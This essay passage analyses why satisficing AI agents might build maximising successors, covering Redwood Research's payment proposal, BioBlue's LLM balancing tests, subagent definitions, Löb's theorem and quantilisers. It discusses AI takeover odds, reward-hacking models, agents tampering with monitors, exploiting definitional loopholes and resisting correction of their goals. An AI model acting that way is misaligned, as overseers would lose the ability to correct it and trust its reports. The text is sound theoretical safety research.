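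The argument doesn't fit the pink-car agent very well. That agent has its goal in readable code, so it can rewrite its decision rule without changing its goal. Salib's case for misgeneralisation concerns systems that learn their goals in training and store them across billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. He acknowledges that this describes present techniques, not every possible AI.

Satisficing also makes an agent more willing to risk building a successor that turns against it. Suppose a maximising successor would reach 0.9999 but has a chance r of turning against its maker before any car is pink. An agent that compares the successor with its own plan, worth 0.96, will build it only if r is below about 4 per cent. The threshold rule, as with the risky rewrite, allows r to be almost 5 per cent. If r is 4.5 per cent, the first agent will refuse to build the successor, but the satisficer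 may build it. If the successor would paint the car first and cause trouble afterwards, the trouble would not deter the satisficer, because its utility function puts no value on what happens later.

Salib's concern wouldn't apply to a disk cleaner either, since it is much less capable than the agent that installs it. An earlier economic model by Joshua Gans is closer to this case. As Salib describes it, Gans assumed that an AI could improve itself only by building narrower models that specialise in gathering power, and that it couldn't give them the right goals. Salib considers both assumptions debatable. An agent that accepted them would have reason to distrust a narrow helper only if the helper was strong enough to compete with it.

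### Giving a model what it wants

Salib's agents hold back because they might lose what they value. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes to give trained models a similar reason by offering them some of what they want in return for cooperating. It is mainly about models that can't yet plausibly overpower their developers.

Training may give a model unintended motives, such as wanting a high score from the program that grades its work. Redwood Research compares such a motive to hunger. Most people would steal if they had no other way to eat, but hunger causes little trouble when food is cheap and available. A developer can easily give a high score, so it could promise one for every task unless the model gets caught doing something dangerous. The proposal excludes motives that are difficult or unsafe to satisfy, such as a wish to influence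 the version of the model that the developer deploys.

To find out how much to pay, developers would offer the model a real choice between a certain payment, perhaps with a bonus for good work, and a 99 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. They would adjust the payment until the model was roughly indifferent. If all its unintended motives are of this kind, the model should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is higher than

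0.99 × its confidence that the developers will pay

If it were 90 per cent confident that the developers would pay, it would need a chance of about 89 per cent. If it were only 50 per cent confident, a chance of 50 per cent would be enough. A model that knows its developers can manipulate its beliefs may find it hard to be confident that they will pay.

Such a model is closer to a capped maximiser than to a threshold satisficer. It would still prefer a certain reward of 1 to a reward of 0.99, but the last hundredth isn't worth risking the rest. The payment removes most of its motive for drastic plans, whereas a threshold rule still permits those plans and only stops requiring the model to prefer them.

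The method can fail if the model also has ambitious aims. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent with one satisfied preference and one unsatisfied preference is still unsatisfied. In Redwood Research's example, 90 per cent of a model's misaligned motivation takes little to satisfy and 10 per cent is ambitious. Once the developers have satisfied the first part, essentially only the ambitious part guides the model, although it could still lose its payment. Redwood Research also expects payment to stop working eventually, because an AI vastly more powerful than humanity could be almost certain of winning.

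A satisfied model might be more useful. If it cheats because it wants a high score, paying it could let it concentrate on doing the work properly, especially where people can't easily check the result. But the same desire may also make it try again after its code has failed a test ten times. Developers could train the paid model to work harder, but it might get used to the payment and no longer find it enough. Redwood Research suggests that there may be a fundamental trade-off between safety and trying hard. If so, developers who want more work from a contented system could turn it into a striving one without the system choosing to change.

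The proposal has had only a very small trial, in which the post's author tried a version of the choice on Claude Opus 4.6 in two conversations, with charity donations among the possible payments. The model generally denied having the kind of preferences the author was looking for. It might have none, or it might have thought that admitting to them would be unwelcome.

### Language models that had to keep a level

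A different way to remove the motive for extremes is to make them count against the agent. Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, takes the idea from organisms, which keep temperature, hunger and other quantities within a range. A simple version gives the agent the utility

U = −Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − tᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the level of each quantity, tᵢ is its target and wᵢ is its importance. Too much is as bad as too little, and a large error in one quantity outweighs small improvements in several others.

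A reader of the post objected that an agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips could run a copy of itself without its dislike of effort, and lose nothing by doing so. Kinniment had also met this objection. Pihlakas disputed that the agent would lose nothing, because a helper that builds ever thicker walls around the paperclips will disturb other things that the agent wants to keep level. With equal weights, correcting the number of clips by 1 gains 1, but pushing energy use 5 above its target loses 25. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid a runaway helper, as long as its utility function includes whatever the helper would damage.

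*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models could keep quantities in balance. It ran each of two smaller models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten times on each task, with 100 steps per run. At every step, the model saw the whole history and a separate score for each objective, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

| Task | Main result |
|---|---|
| Harvest a resource that grows back | Haiku took too much, GPT-4o mini too little |
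| Keep one quantity near its target | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Keep two independent quantities near their targets | Both models sometimes pushed one far above its target |
| Divide up to ten units a step between two growing totals | Both models tended to favour one total and neglect the other |

In the most extreme of the printed runs, GPT-4o mini had to keep two quantities near 100. From step 31 it raised its request for the second by five at a time, with a few interruptions, until it was asking for 325 units. That quantity finished 10,978 above its target. In another run, the model kept both quantities close to their targets for about 40 steps before the second began to climb, eventually reaching 227 above its target.

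Pihlakas and Kuriakose read through the logs, marked recurring patterns and published examples, but they don't give failure rates. Some runs succeeded throughout, and many went well for tens of steps before failing. In the task with two growing totals, telling the model that it needed to balance them helped but didn't prevent every failure.

They describe the failures as resembling runaway optimisers. The models behaved like runaway optimisers, but they were not optimising their scores. A request for 325 units earned 325 points for consumption, but by then the penalty for being too far above the target was about 110,000 points a step. In the task with two totals, Haiku gave all ten units to the first total at almost every step from step 11 onwards. Over the whole run, it earned about 254 points from harvesting, but it lost 460 points to the imbalance penalty in the last step alone.

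GPT-4o mini failed in the other direction, by harvesting too little. Late in one run, it was taking two, three and four units in rotation, and the resource was back at its maximum of 20 units after every step. By the regrowth formula, it could have taken five units every time and the resource would still have returned to 20. If the models simply had a tendency to maximise, it is hard to see why this one would take only three units on average.

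Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may copy the pattern of its own recent answers, which fits both the repeated increase of five and the cycle of two, three and four. They also suggest that models may fall back on maximising when they are uncertain, or that training may teach them to add objectives together, so that a gain in one seems to make up for neglect of another. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, a plan for further work, proposes a common measure of over-optimisation and ways to reduce it. According to the plan, the models "occasionally" switch to a single unlimited objective.

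With one quantity, both models could correct a small error and then wait, which is some evidence against the view that "push a little" is an unnatural pattern for a language model. They had trouble waiting when there were two quantities, although the two were independent and each was as simple to manage as the single quantity.

Neither model followed a threshold rule or could modify itself, so the tests can't show how often a satisficer would become a maximiser. They are more relevant to the arithmetic of repeated changes, since a model that made sensible choices at first could still go wrong over 100 steps. Pihlakas reports that models which switch to runaway behaviour usually don't recover. In the earlier calculation, that would mean a low rate of removal, which allows even a rare failure to dominate eventually. But the published results don't include counts of how often the models failed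 or recovered, so they can't be used to estimate either rate.

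## Rules about what the agent may build

The most direct way to stop a satisficer from building a maximiser is to forbid it. LessWrong's entry on mild optimisation includes roughly this requirement. Building a second AI that optimises hard should not count as a mild way to do a job, even if it takes the first AI very little work, but building one that is as mild as required might count.

### The clause written out

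Call the new rule R. It approves a policy if

1. the policy's expected utility is at least θ,
2. every part or successor that the policy brings about is mild, and
3. every such part or successor that can itself build things also follows R.

The second condition covers whatever a policy "brings about", not just what the agent means to build, because the concern on LessWrong also includes optimisers that arise as side effects, inside the agent or around it. Without the third condition, the pink-car agent could build a mild successor that lacks the clause, which could then build a maximiser.

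R refers to itself, which causes no problem when the agent builds something that builds nothing further, but does when the agent wants to make a copy of itself, which may make another copy, and so on. On a strict reading, a thing passes R only if its line of descendants ends after finitely many steps, so the copy fails. The copy can pass on a looser reading, which requires only that neither it nor any of its descendants is a hard optimiser. An agent that has to maintain itself indefinitely needs the looser reading, but then someone has to guarantee that an endless line of descendants contains no hard optimiser.

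The designer must also decide how far a successor's version of R may differ from its maker's. Sally, the game-show contestant, could not reach her target of 9 paperclips under her old rule. R forbids her to become a maximiser, so if her successor must keep the same target, no successor is acceptable. If successors may have any target, Sally can raise hers to 10 for the show, but the pink-car agent can also raise its threshold to 0.9999, which it can meet only by seizing every car.

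Allowing only small differences doesn't solve this. Suppose each successor may use 1 per cent more computation on a search than its maker did. After 70 generations the limit has doubled, and after 700 it is about a thousand times the original. The clause therefore has to compare every descendant with the first agent.

A similar difficulty arises because almost any plan has some tiny probability of leading to a hard optimiser. If R required that probability to be zero, the agent could hardly do anything. If R gave every change its own allowance, the total risk would grow with each change. The agent could start with a total allowance of 1 per cent, use at most half of what remains on each change, and give its successors a share of the rest. The total risk would then never exceed 1 per cent. But if each change used its full half, the tenth would get only about a thousandth of 1 per cent, and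 the agent soon couldn't build anything that carries a noticeable risk.

### What counts as a hard optimiser

The second condition needs a test for mildness that a designer can write down. The pink-car agent might reasonably use a thermostat to keep the garage warm while the paint dries, a routine that sorts paint shops by distance, and a professional painter. A good test would allow all three but reject the disk cleaner from the earlier example, which compared four deletion plans and chose the one that left the fewest bytes.

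| Possible sign of a hard optimiser | Thermostat | Sorting routine | Hired painter | Disk cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one result out of a vast number | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Goes on acting on the world unsupervised | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plans with a detailed model of the world | No | No | Yes | No |

Twenty shops can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, and the sorting routine accepts only the right one. By the first test it is an extremely hard optimiser, while the cleaner, with its four plans, is not. The second test flags the cleaner but also the thermostat and the painter, and the third flags only the painter. No combination of the three tests will work, because the thermostat and the cleaner get the same result on each.

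Unlike the cleaner, the thermostat has a level at which it stops. But a cleaner with a target of 0 bytes also has one, and it is no safer than a cleaner that minimises disk use. The test would have to judge whether the level is sensible, which depends on what the disk is for.

A rule that exempted all simple devices would allow the thermostat, but also the disk cleaner. Exempting people would allow the painter, but the agent could also hire a programmer to write a maximiser. Without that exemption, the agent couldn't hire anybody who tries hard to do a good job.

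In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), Armstrong argued that it is almost impossible to define a subagent. He asked whether a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code that sit on different computers and occasionally communicate would count as one. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be a work of art or a slow computer. An idea that spreads through the human population might make everyone a subagent.

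The best definition Armstrong had found was that a subagent is an intelligence that plans and reacts. If a meteor heading for Earth would ordinarily have a huge effect on the future, but something would deflect it, then a planner is probably present. An AI could get round this definition by building a helper that ignores meteors, or whatever other event the definition uses. Armstrong also imagined an alien agent on an asteroid that will take over the solar system only if it detects no subagent on Earth. The test would then be wrong in both cases, since there would be a large reaction without a subagent and none with one. In *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), he remarked that an imperfect definition is an excuse to create a subagent that skirts the definition's limits.

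That remark fits an agent that wants a forbidden helper better than it fits a satisficer that already has several mild plans available. If the pink-car agent never looks for ways around the definition, a loophole matters only when the agent happens to build something the definition fails to cover. But a part that searches hard to improve its own score may introduce a motive to look for loopholes, and R relies on the definition to keep such parts out.

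Armstrong considered limiting the AI's influence instead of defining a subagent. Methods that reduce an AI's impact on the world would allow subagents but stop them from changing much. He found this useful but perhaps not robust, because any gap in the definition of influence would leave the subagents free to act. He thought the most promising version was to motivate the AI to erase all traces of its existence, since a leftover subagent would presumably be a trace. If the AI's job leaves behind a pink car, the car is also a trace, so the designer would have to exempt the result of the job and anything needed to make it last.

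### Forbidding some things or allowing only some

A designer without a general definition of what to forbid could instead list specific forbidden designs. The agent would lose little ability, because it could still build everything else. But the list protects only against designs its author thought of. Suppose 1,000 hard-optimising designs would do a certain job, and the list covers 999 of them. An agent that picks one of the 1,000 at random gets caught 99.9 per cent of the time, but an agent that keeps trying until one passes always ends up with the unlisted design.

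A list of the only things the agent may build fails more safely than a list of things it may not build, because forgetting an item makes the agent less capable but no less mild. The list of permitted things might include sorting routines, a thermostat for the garage, and orders to three known paint shops. If all three shops close, the agent has to stop and ask.

A commenter on Armstrong's 2015 post suggested that an AI should ask permission before doing anything new. If the AI wrote 100 new routines a day and its owner spent 15 minutes reviewing each one, each day's reviews would take 25 hours.

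The items on the list must also be safe in combination. Even a spreadsheet, if it is flexible enough, can run any calculation, including a search for the best way to get cars painted. This may be why the limit given on LessWrong is so low, at computations no more complicated than a pocket calculator's. An agent within that limit could sort a few shops but couldn't write itself a route planner.

Another commenter thought banning the creation of other superintelligences would be easier than banning every subagent. A limit on ability would allow the sorting routine, the thermostat and the painter, as well as the disk cleaner.

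### What happens when an agent can change its goal

Even a perfect definition is useless if the agent deletes the clause that contains it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt and colleagues worked out which agents keep their utility function when they can replace it at any moment. In their example, a chess program whose utility is the reward for winning finds a bug that lets it type a command instead of a move. The command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

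"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" compares three kinds of agent: hedonistic, ignorant and realistic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chess program wins 60 per cent of its games if it keeps winning at chess as its goal and 1 per cent if it drops that goal.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later moves to come from | Value of leaving the goal alone | Value of the command |
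|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present policy or a later one | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Whatever policy it will have then | 0.6 | 0.01 |

The hedonistic agent types the command, because it will then count every position as a win. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options, because it doesn't realise the change will affect how it plays. It won't seek the change, but it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent expects that the change would make it play badly and lose games it now cares about winning, so it leaves its goal alone.

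Everitt and colleagues prove each of these results in general. They count it as an advantage that the designer of a realistic agent doesn't have to add a penalty for self-modification, because some changes are useful. For example, an agent might modify itself to choose the same moves faster, and it would be hard to write a penalty that spared only changes of that sort.

The theorem has limits that are relevant to R. It covers changes to the agent's utility function or policy, but not to the information the agent receives. The realistic chess program might still alter the chessboard software to report wins. If a designer measured mildness with a monitor and rewarded the agent for a good reading, the theorem would not rule out tampering with the monitor.

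More importantly, the theorem covers only the utility function, not everything else the designer put into the agent. Everitt and colleagues give exploration as an example. Designers often make a learning agent take occasional random actions so that it doesn't get stuck with a false picture of the world. Random actions usually lower expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove the exploration rule but keep its utility function. An agent whose designers intended its utility function to change as it learned would likewise have an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

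A maximiser has reason to remove a mildness rule imposed from outside, just as it has reason to remove exploration, because removing either raises its expected utility. The better the agent is at preserving its goal, the more reliably it will recognise that the rule interferes with that goal.

### Three places to put the clause

R can avoid this fate. The realistic agent judges a proposed change by expected utility alone, and exploration scores lower on that measure. An agent that applies R to every policy, including policies that alter R, will reject any policy that creates a successor without the clause. It therefore approves only successors that follow R, so R is reflectively stable by construction. This works only if the agent can tell which successors follow R and which parts are mild.

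It also depends on the agent applying R to every change. For R to have applied when the disk cleaner deleted the "good enough" check to free space, the agent would have had to recognise that deletion as creating a successor.

A designer could instead put the clause into the utility function, for instance by subtracting a large amount if anything the agent has brought about is a hard optimiser. A realistic agent would then have a reason to keep the clause. The proof by Everitt and colleagues doesn't strictly cover this case, because it assumes utility doesn't depend on self-modifications. But the argument that an agent will protect what it values still applies.

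But this utility gives a maximiser a new quantity to maximise, its certainty that it has not caused a hard optimiser to exist. It might monitor the painter it hired for the rest of his life, in case he uses his fee to build one. A maximiser that cares about the official definition will also prefer a helper that falls just outside it, if that helper makes a pink car more likely.

An agent that protects its utility function will also protect any mistakes in it. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist if its designers want to correct a wrongly specified first utility function. The first version of the clause would almost certainly need correcting, since nobody has a satisfactory definition of a hard optimiser.

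The third possibility is machinery that the agent can't alter. A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post by Yudkowsky, sketched an AI with a fixed algorithm for thinking, a fixed algorithm for decisions that contains the goal, and a store of beliefs that can change. If such an AI came to think that it should overwrite all its beliefs with the digits of pi, it couldn't. One weakness the commenter saw is that the fixed thinking algorithm can't adapt to new kinds of belief. Another is that a fixed goal makes sense only in terms of beliefs, which can change.

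Fixed machinery can also run programs that its designer never saw. Another commenter gave the example of the universal Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer whose rules never change but that can imitate any other computer whose description it reads. Similarly, a fixed decision algorithm that can carry out arbitrary instructions could run a maximiser as data without changing any locked component.

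One of Armstrong's readers observed that humans are powerful minds but have not managed to make subagents as capable as themselves, so a mind can be powerful without that ability. Someone replied that humans would be considerably better at making subagents if they could copy and edit their brains. Somebody also proposed keeping an AI away from its own source code, perhaps with specialised hardware. The reply was that this is possible but adds another thing that can fail. The AI might learn a lot about itself by watching how it runs, and a world that has built one AI will contain plenty of tools for building others.

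### Acting only on a proof

Wherever the clause appears, the agent has to check that a successor satisfies it. Testing the successor on a few thousand examples leaves some chance of error, which adds up over many changes. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff therefore studied agents that act only on mathematical proof.

Yudkowsky explained that if the axioms behind a proof are true, the proof is as safe for the thousandth change as for the first. He thought such proofs were realistic only for some changes at some stages of an AI's development, when the AI is rewriting code on an almost perfectly predictable computer chip. He didn't expect anyone to have such proofs about the world outside the chip.

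These agents are called "tiling" agents because each approves the construction of another very like itself, as one tile follows another across a floor. The simplest version has a goal, such as a pink car, and a formal system T, which consists of axioms and exact rules for deriving statements from them. A proof in T is a finite list of steps that a program can check one by one. The agent takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action will achieve the goal.

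Suppose that the agent, the parent, wants to build a child with the same goal, the same system T and the same rule. The parent can't check each of the child's future actions in advance, because that would mean doing all the child's thinking itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required that trust in a successor come from general facts about how it decides, rather than from predictions of what it will do. They named this requirement the Vingean principle.

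The parent's reasoning would have to go like this:

1. The child will act only if it has a proof in T that its action leads to a pink car.
2. Whatever T proves about pink cars is true.
3. So whatever the child does will lead to a pink car.

The argument fails at the second step, because the parent acts only on proofs in T and so needs that step to be a theorem of T. This is despite the step looking like the least doubtful of the three, since the parent already relies on T for everything it does.

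### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that, for any statement X, if a system like T proves "if T proves X, then X is true", then T proves X. So unless T can prove X, it can't prove that X would be true if T proved it.

To see why, let X be "the car will be pink", and suppose T proves "if T proves X, then X is true". We can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then X is true". The argument then runs as follows.

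1. Suppose T proves L. T can also verify that proof, so it proves the statement "T proves L". Since L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then X is true", T can put the two together and prove X.
2. T is strong enough to carry out the reasoning in step 1. So T proves "if T proves L, then T proves X".
3. By assumption, T also proves "if T proves X, then X is true". Joining this to step 2, T proves "if T proves L, then X is true".
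4. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. By step 1, T proves X.

The argument works for any statement X, true or false. If T could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if T proves it, then T could prove every statement, including "doing nothing will turn the car pink". The agent's rule would then allow it to do nothing. A sound T therefore can't contain the parent's second step, so the parent can't approve a child that reasons exactly as it does, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

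One way around this problem is to give the parent a stronger system. Let T₁ be T with the added axiom that whatever T proves is true. A parent that uses T₁ can trust a child that uses T. But T₁ can't prove that whatever T₁ proves is true, so the child's system has to be weaker than the parent's. A parent that starts ten levels above T can have ten generations of trusted descendants, but the last of them can't trust a successor. The strict reading of R also requires the line of descendants to end.

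Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but said these only partly solved the underlying puzzles. Their extension to probabilities and expected utility was very crude, and they left open the problem of finding a basic decision rule for self-modifying agents that reason with probabilities. One reader objected to Yudkowsky that the model was one of perhaps 10^10 possible models of AI, so it was unlikely to matter. Yudkowsky replied that a formal starting point, even a wrong one, lets people state exactly what it lacks.

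Tiling would not make an agent mild, even without the obstacle. A tiling agent is reflectively consistent, meaning it approves successors like itself, but it doesn't reject other kinds. If its goal is a pink car and it proves that a maximiser will paint a car pink, it approves the maximiser. The agent resembles a satisficer that demands certainty, and Yudkowsky gave "satisficing is too weak" as one reason why the paper had no good rule for agents with limited computing power. For the proof to cover mildness, the designer would have to write mildness into the goal, as "a pink car, and no hard optimiser built along the way", and then define "hard optimiser" in the language of T.

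### Tiling with probabilities

Demski and colleagues start from Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Under their definition, which does not mention proof, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the opportunity.

Their most ambitious theorem concerns an agent that works out its response to one situation at a time, like the one that pressed the red and green buttons. It proves that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, given five assumptions:

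- Making a change to itself is worth exactly as much as outwardly imitating the change and later behaving as the change would have forced it to.
- Each change alters the agent's response to only one other situation, and can't force further changes.
- The agent expects its best choice in one situation to fit its best choice in another, which rules out the trap with the buttons.
- The agent knows that it will follow its decision rule, though not which action the rule will select.
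- The agent expects that leaving a later choice to its rule will turn out at least as well as fixing the best choice now.

The proof is short. Forcing a later response can't do better than the best combination of present and later responses. By the last assumption, the agent already expects to do as well as that combination if it leaves the later choice to its rule, so it has nothing to gain from forcing the response.

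Demski and colleagues admit the last assumption is strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, which comes close to violating the Vingean principle. The limit on changes is also severe, though they expect a better theorem could relax it. Some limit may always remain for agents that learn, because no agent can observe all the consequences of a permanent change in finite time.

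*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to this work, claims to weaken the last assumption. If the agent's estimate of its later choice is off by at most ε, self-modification can look better by at most ε. The follow-up also gives conditions under which a learning agent's errors average to zero over time. Even if the proofs are right, errors can recur forever and still average to zero, as long as they become rare enough. Rare errors hardly matter for ordinary decisions, but a single error could lead the agent to change itself irreversibly.

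None of these theorems is about mild agents, and a threshold rule can permit a change that the agent doesn't prefer. Demski and colleagues also doubt that a desirable property will generally persist on its own, because the argument for its persistence relies on other properties of the agent, which have to persist too. A designer therefore couldn't prove that R is stable and then add it to an arbitrary agent. The proof would also have to cover how the agent forms beliefs, predicts its successors and recognises its own parts.

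### Programs that come with a proof

Even if somebody defined mildness exactly, the agent would have no general way to check whether a program has it. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, states that no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it is mild. For any program P, we can write a second program that runs P with its outputs disconnected and starts a hard optimiser if P finishes. The second program is mild exactly when P runs for ever. A procedure that could tell whether any program is mild could therefore also tell whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

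A real computer has finite memory, so in principle somebody could run the program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state. But this is impractical, because even a kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states. The theorem also covers only what programs do, so an agent can still easily check how a program is written, such as whether it contains a particular line of code or has a fixed limit on its running time.

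The agent can build only programs that come with a proof of mildness and refuse the rest, so it doesn't need to classify every program. Proofs are often hard to find, but checking one is mechanical. A short proof could show, for example, that a routine does nothing but sort twenty addresses in a fixed number of steps and write to its own memory, or that a disk cleaner deletes only files marked as caches.

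In effect, such an agent has a list of things it may build, and it can add to that list without asking its owner. It will reject many mild programs because it has no proof that they are mild. The loss would be greatest among parts that learn. A route planner made of billions of trained numbers may be harmless, but nobody knows how to prove much about what it will do on a road it has never seen. The painter can't supply a proof either.

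Everitt and colleagues describe an earlier design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, that uses the same kind of check for a different purpose. It may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. A mild agent would instead have to prove that the new program is mild and follows R. This check is safer only if mildness is defined correctly, because the proof guarantees only that the program meets the definition.

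The search for programs can itself find loopholes in the definition of "mild". Suppose one part of the agent suggests programs and another checks proofs that they are mild, where "mild" means that a program considers no more than 1,000 plans. A suggester that looks hard for the most useful program might propose one that considers only the plan of ordering the best plan money can buy from an outside company. The checker would approve this program because its proof would be valid.

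## Decision rules meant to stay mild

A clause that forbids an agent to build hard optimisers has to define them, and nobody has a satisfactory definition. The agent would not need this clause if its ordinary decision rule already avoided building them, and several researchers have proposed rules with that aim. Each rule has to prevent the agent from turning into a maximiser and from installing the cleaner that minimises disk usage without limit.

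### A ceiling on expected utility

The threshold rule sets no upper limit on a policy's score, so a maximiser normally passes. Armstrong's 2017 post *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* describes a *doubly bounded satisficer*, which tries to keep the expected value of its utility function U between a lower and an upper bound. In general it won't turn itself into a maximiser of U, which might push the expected value above the upper bound, or into a minimiser of U, which might push it below the lower one.

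In one of Armstrong's examples, the agent will see two random numbers between 0 and 1 and then choose one of them as its utility. The bounds lie just either side of 1/2. An agent that tosses a coin to choose has an expected utility of 1/2, which is within the bounds. A maximiser always takes the larger number, which averages 2/3. That is above the upper bound, so the maximiser isn't an acceptable successor.

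An agent that takes the larger number with probability p, and otherwise the smaller, has an expected utility of

(1 − p) × 1/3 + p × 2/3 = (1 + p)/3

With slightly wider bounds of 0.45 and 0.55, p can be anything from 0.35 to 0.65. But if the bounds lie just either side of 2/3, only maximising U and policies very close to it are acceptable. A designer who wants to exclude maximisers therefore has to know roughly how well a maximiser would do, and set the upper bound below that.

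The ceiling also excludes only maximisers of U. Armstrong considers a second utility function, which is 1 if U ends up between the bounds and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent can predict the result of every policy exactly, it can turn itself into a maximiser of this second function and stay within its bounds. In the example with two random numbers, usually neither falls inside a very narrow band, so the new agent is indifferent between them. Choosing by coin toss gives an expected U of 1/2, which is acceptable, but taking the larger number gives about 2/3, which is too high. Armstrong claims only that his agent doesn't turn into a maximiser of U directly.

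### What the ceiling lets through

Suppose the pink-car agent has a floor of 0.95 and a ceiling of 0.97. Spraying one car is worth 0.96, so it is allowed. Seizing every car is worth 0.9999, and reliably rewriting itself into a maximiser is worth nearly as much, so the ceiling rules out both.

The agent may accept an unreliable rewrite, though, even as it turns down the safe one. If the unreliable rewrite has a chance of between about 3 and 5 per cent of wrecking the agent, its expected utility lies within the bounds. The ceiling also limits only the chance of a pink car, not the scale of what the agent does to get one. The agent could seize every car, paint them all, and then hold a lottery with a 4 per cent chance that it strips the paint off again.

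The disk cleaner does even better under this rule. Keeping everything and dropping only the caches are both worth 0.99, which is over the ceiling. Of the four plans, only the two that delete the backups pass, so the agent would accept the cleaner that never stops and reject the one that stops at the caches. Raising the ceiling to 0.99 allows the harmless plans again without excluding the harmful ones.

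Armstrong presents the design as a curiosity and says it isn't directly useful. But it shows that an agent can have a consistent rule for judging its successors without being a maximiser or wanting to become one.

### When the agent would rather not know

A doubly bounded satisficer may avoid information. Suppose the agent with the two random numbers always takes the larger one when its rule doesn't decide the matter, and can't change this habit. If it chooses without seeing the numbers, either option has an expected value of 1/2, which is within its bounds. If it looks first, it will nearly always find that neither number is in the band, take the larger, and average about 2/3, which is above the band. Before the draw, it therefore has a reason not to look.

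An agent that can modify itself has no such reason to avoid looking at the numbers, because it can first turn itself into an agent that ignores them. Armstrong concludes that information never has negative value for an agent that can self-modify before receiving it. Self-modification causes most of the problems elsewhere in this subject, but here it lets the agent look at the numbers.

Avoiding information makes even more sense if the acceptable values have a gap between them. Suppose the agent accepts an expected utility from 0.2 to 0.3 or from 0.7 to 0.8. It would accept a policy worth 0.25 or one worth 0.75. But if a piece of news is equally likely to lead it to either policy, its expected utility before the news is 0.5, which is in the gap.

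### Drawing from the top of a distribution

Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser* starts from a *base distribution*, which gives each available action a probability. The designer chooses this distribution so that a random draw from it is unlikely to do much harm. It might describe what a person would do in the agent's place. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the distribution, and draws one of those at random. Unlike a satisficer, it has no set level of expected utility to reach. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, describes such an agent as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

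If p(a) is the base probability of action a, the quantiliser chooses a with probability

P(a) = p(a)/q

if a is among the actions it keeps, and never chooses a otherwise. An action on the boundary counts in part. The following table applies this to the pink car, with invented base probabilities.

| Action | Base probability | Expected utility | Probability when q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the job off | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
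| Use up the old tin | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Spray one car | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.5 |
| Spray three cars | 0.049998 | 0.999 | 0.49998 |
| Become a maximiser | 0.000001 | 0.9998 | 0.00001 |
| Seize every car | 0.000001 | 0.9999 | 0.00001 |

The quantiliser nearly always sprays one car or three, and its expected utility is about 0.98, compared with about 0.43 for drawing from the whole base distribution. The base distribution also stops the result from depending on how the agent lists its plans. If the agent splits "seize every car" into two versions, each gets half of the original plan's probability.

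An agent can get much the same effect without ranking every possible action. It can draw ten actions from the base distribution and take the best. Each draw produces a given action with its base probability, so the agent chooses that action with at most ten times its base probability.

### The limit on hidden costs

Taylor's main result concerns costs that the utility function leaves out. In her example, an agent whose job is to make money on the stock market doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which can be zero but not negative. The quantiliser never chooses any action with more than 1/q times its base probability, so

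Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) c(a)

The sum on the right is the expected cost of drawing from the base distribution. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 therefore has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the hidden costs are.

A quantiliser gets at least as much expected utility as any other rule with the same guarantee. To guarantee the limit for every possible cost, a rule can't give any action more than 1/q times its base probability, because that action might carry the whole cost. Under that cap, an agent gets the most expected utility by giving the best actions as much probability as the cap allows and the others none, which is quantilising. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) describes the resulting trade-off. At q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution and takes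 on the same hidden costs. As q falls, the agent gets more utility but a weaker guarantee, and a pure optimiser has no guarantee.

The limit applies to building a maximiser if we set the cost to 1 for any action that builds one and 0 for everything else. The expected cost is then just the probability of building a maximiser. If the base probability is one in a million and q is 0.01, the chance is at most one in 10,000 per choice. Over 1,000 choices it is at most

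1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1

or 10 per cent. The choices may influence one another, as long as the base probability stays at one in a million whatever has happened so far.

Ten per cent is a lot for a mistake that might be irreversible. The designer would have to raise q to 0.1 to bring the total below 1 per cent, and to 1 to bring it down to 0.1 per cent. With q at 1, the agent would do no better than the people it imitates.

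### Whether a quantiliser turns down the maximiser

MIRI expects quantilisers to escape the objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser. Maximising is often an effective way to satisfice, but not necessarily to quantilise. A quantiliser will avoid delegating to a maximiser if its base distribution makes doing so "bizarre".

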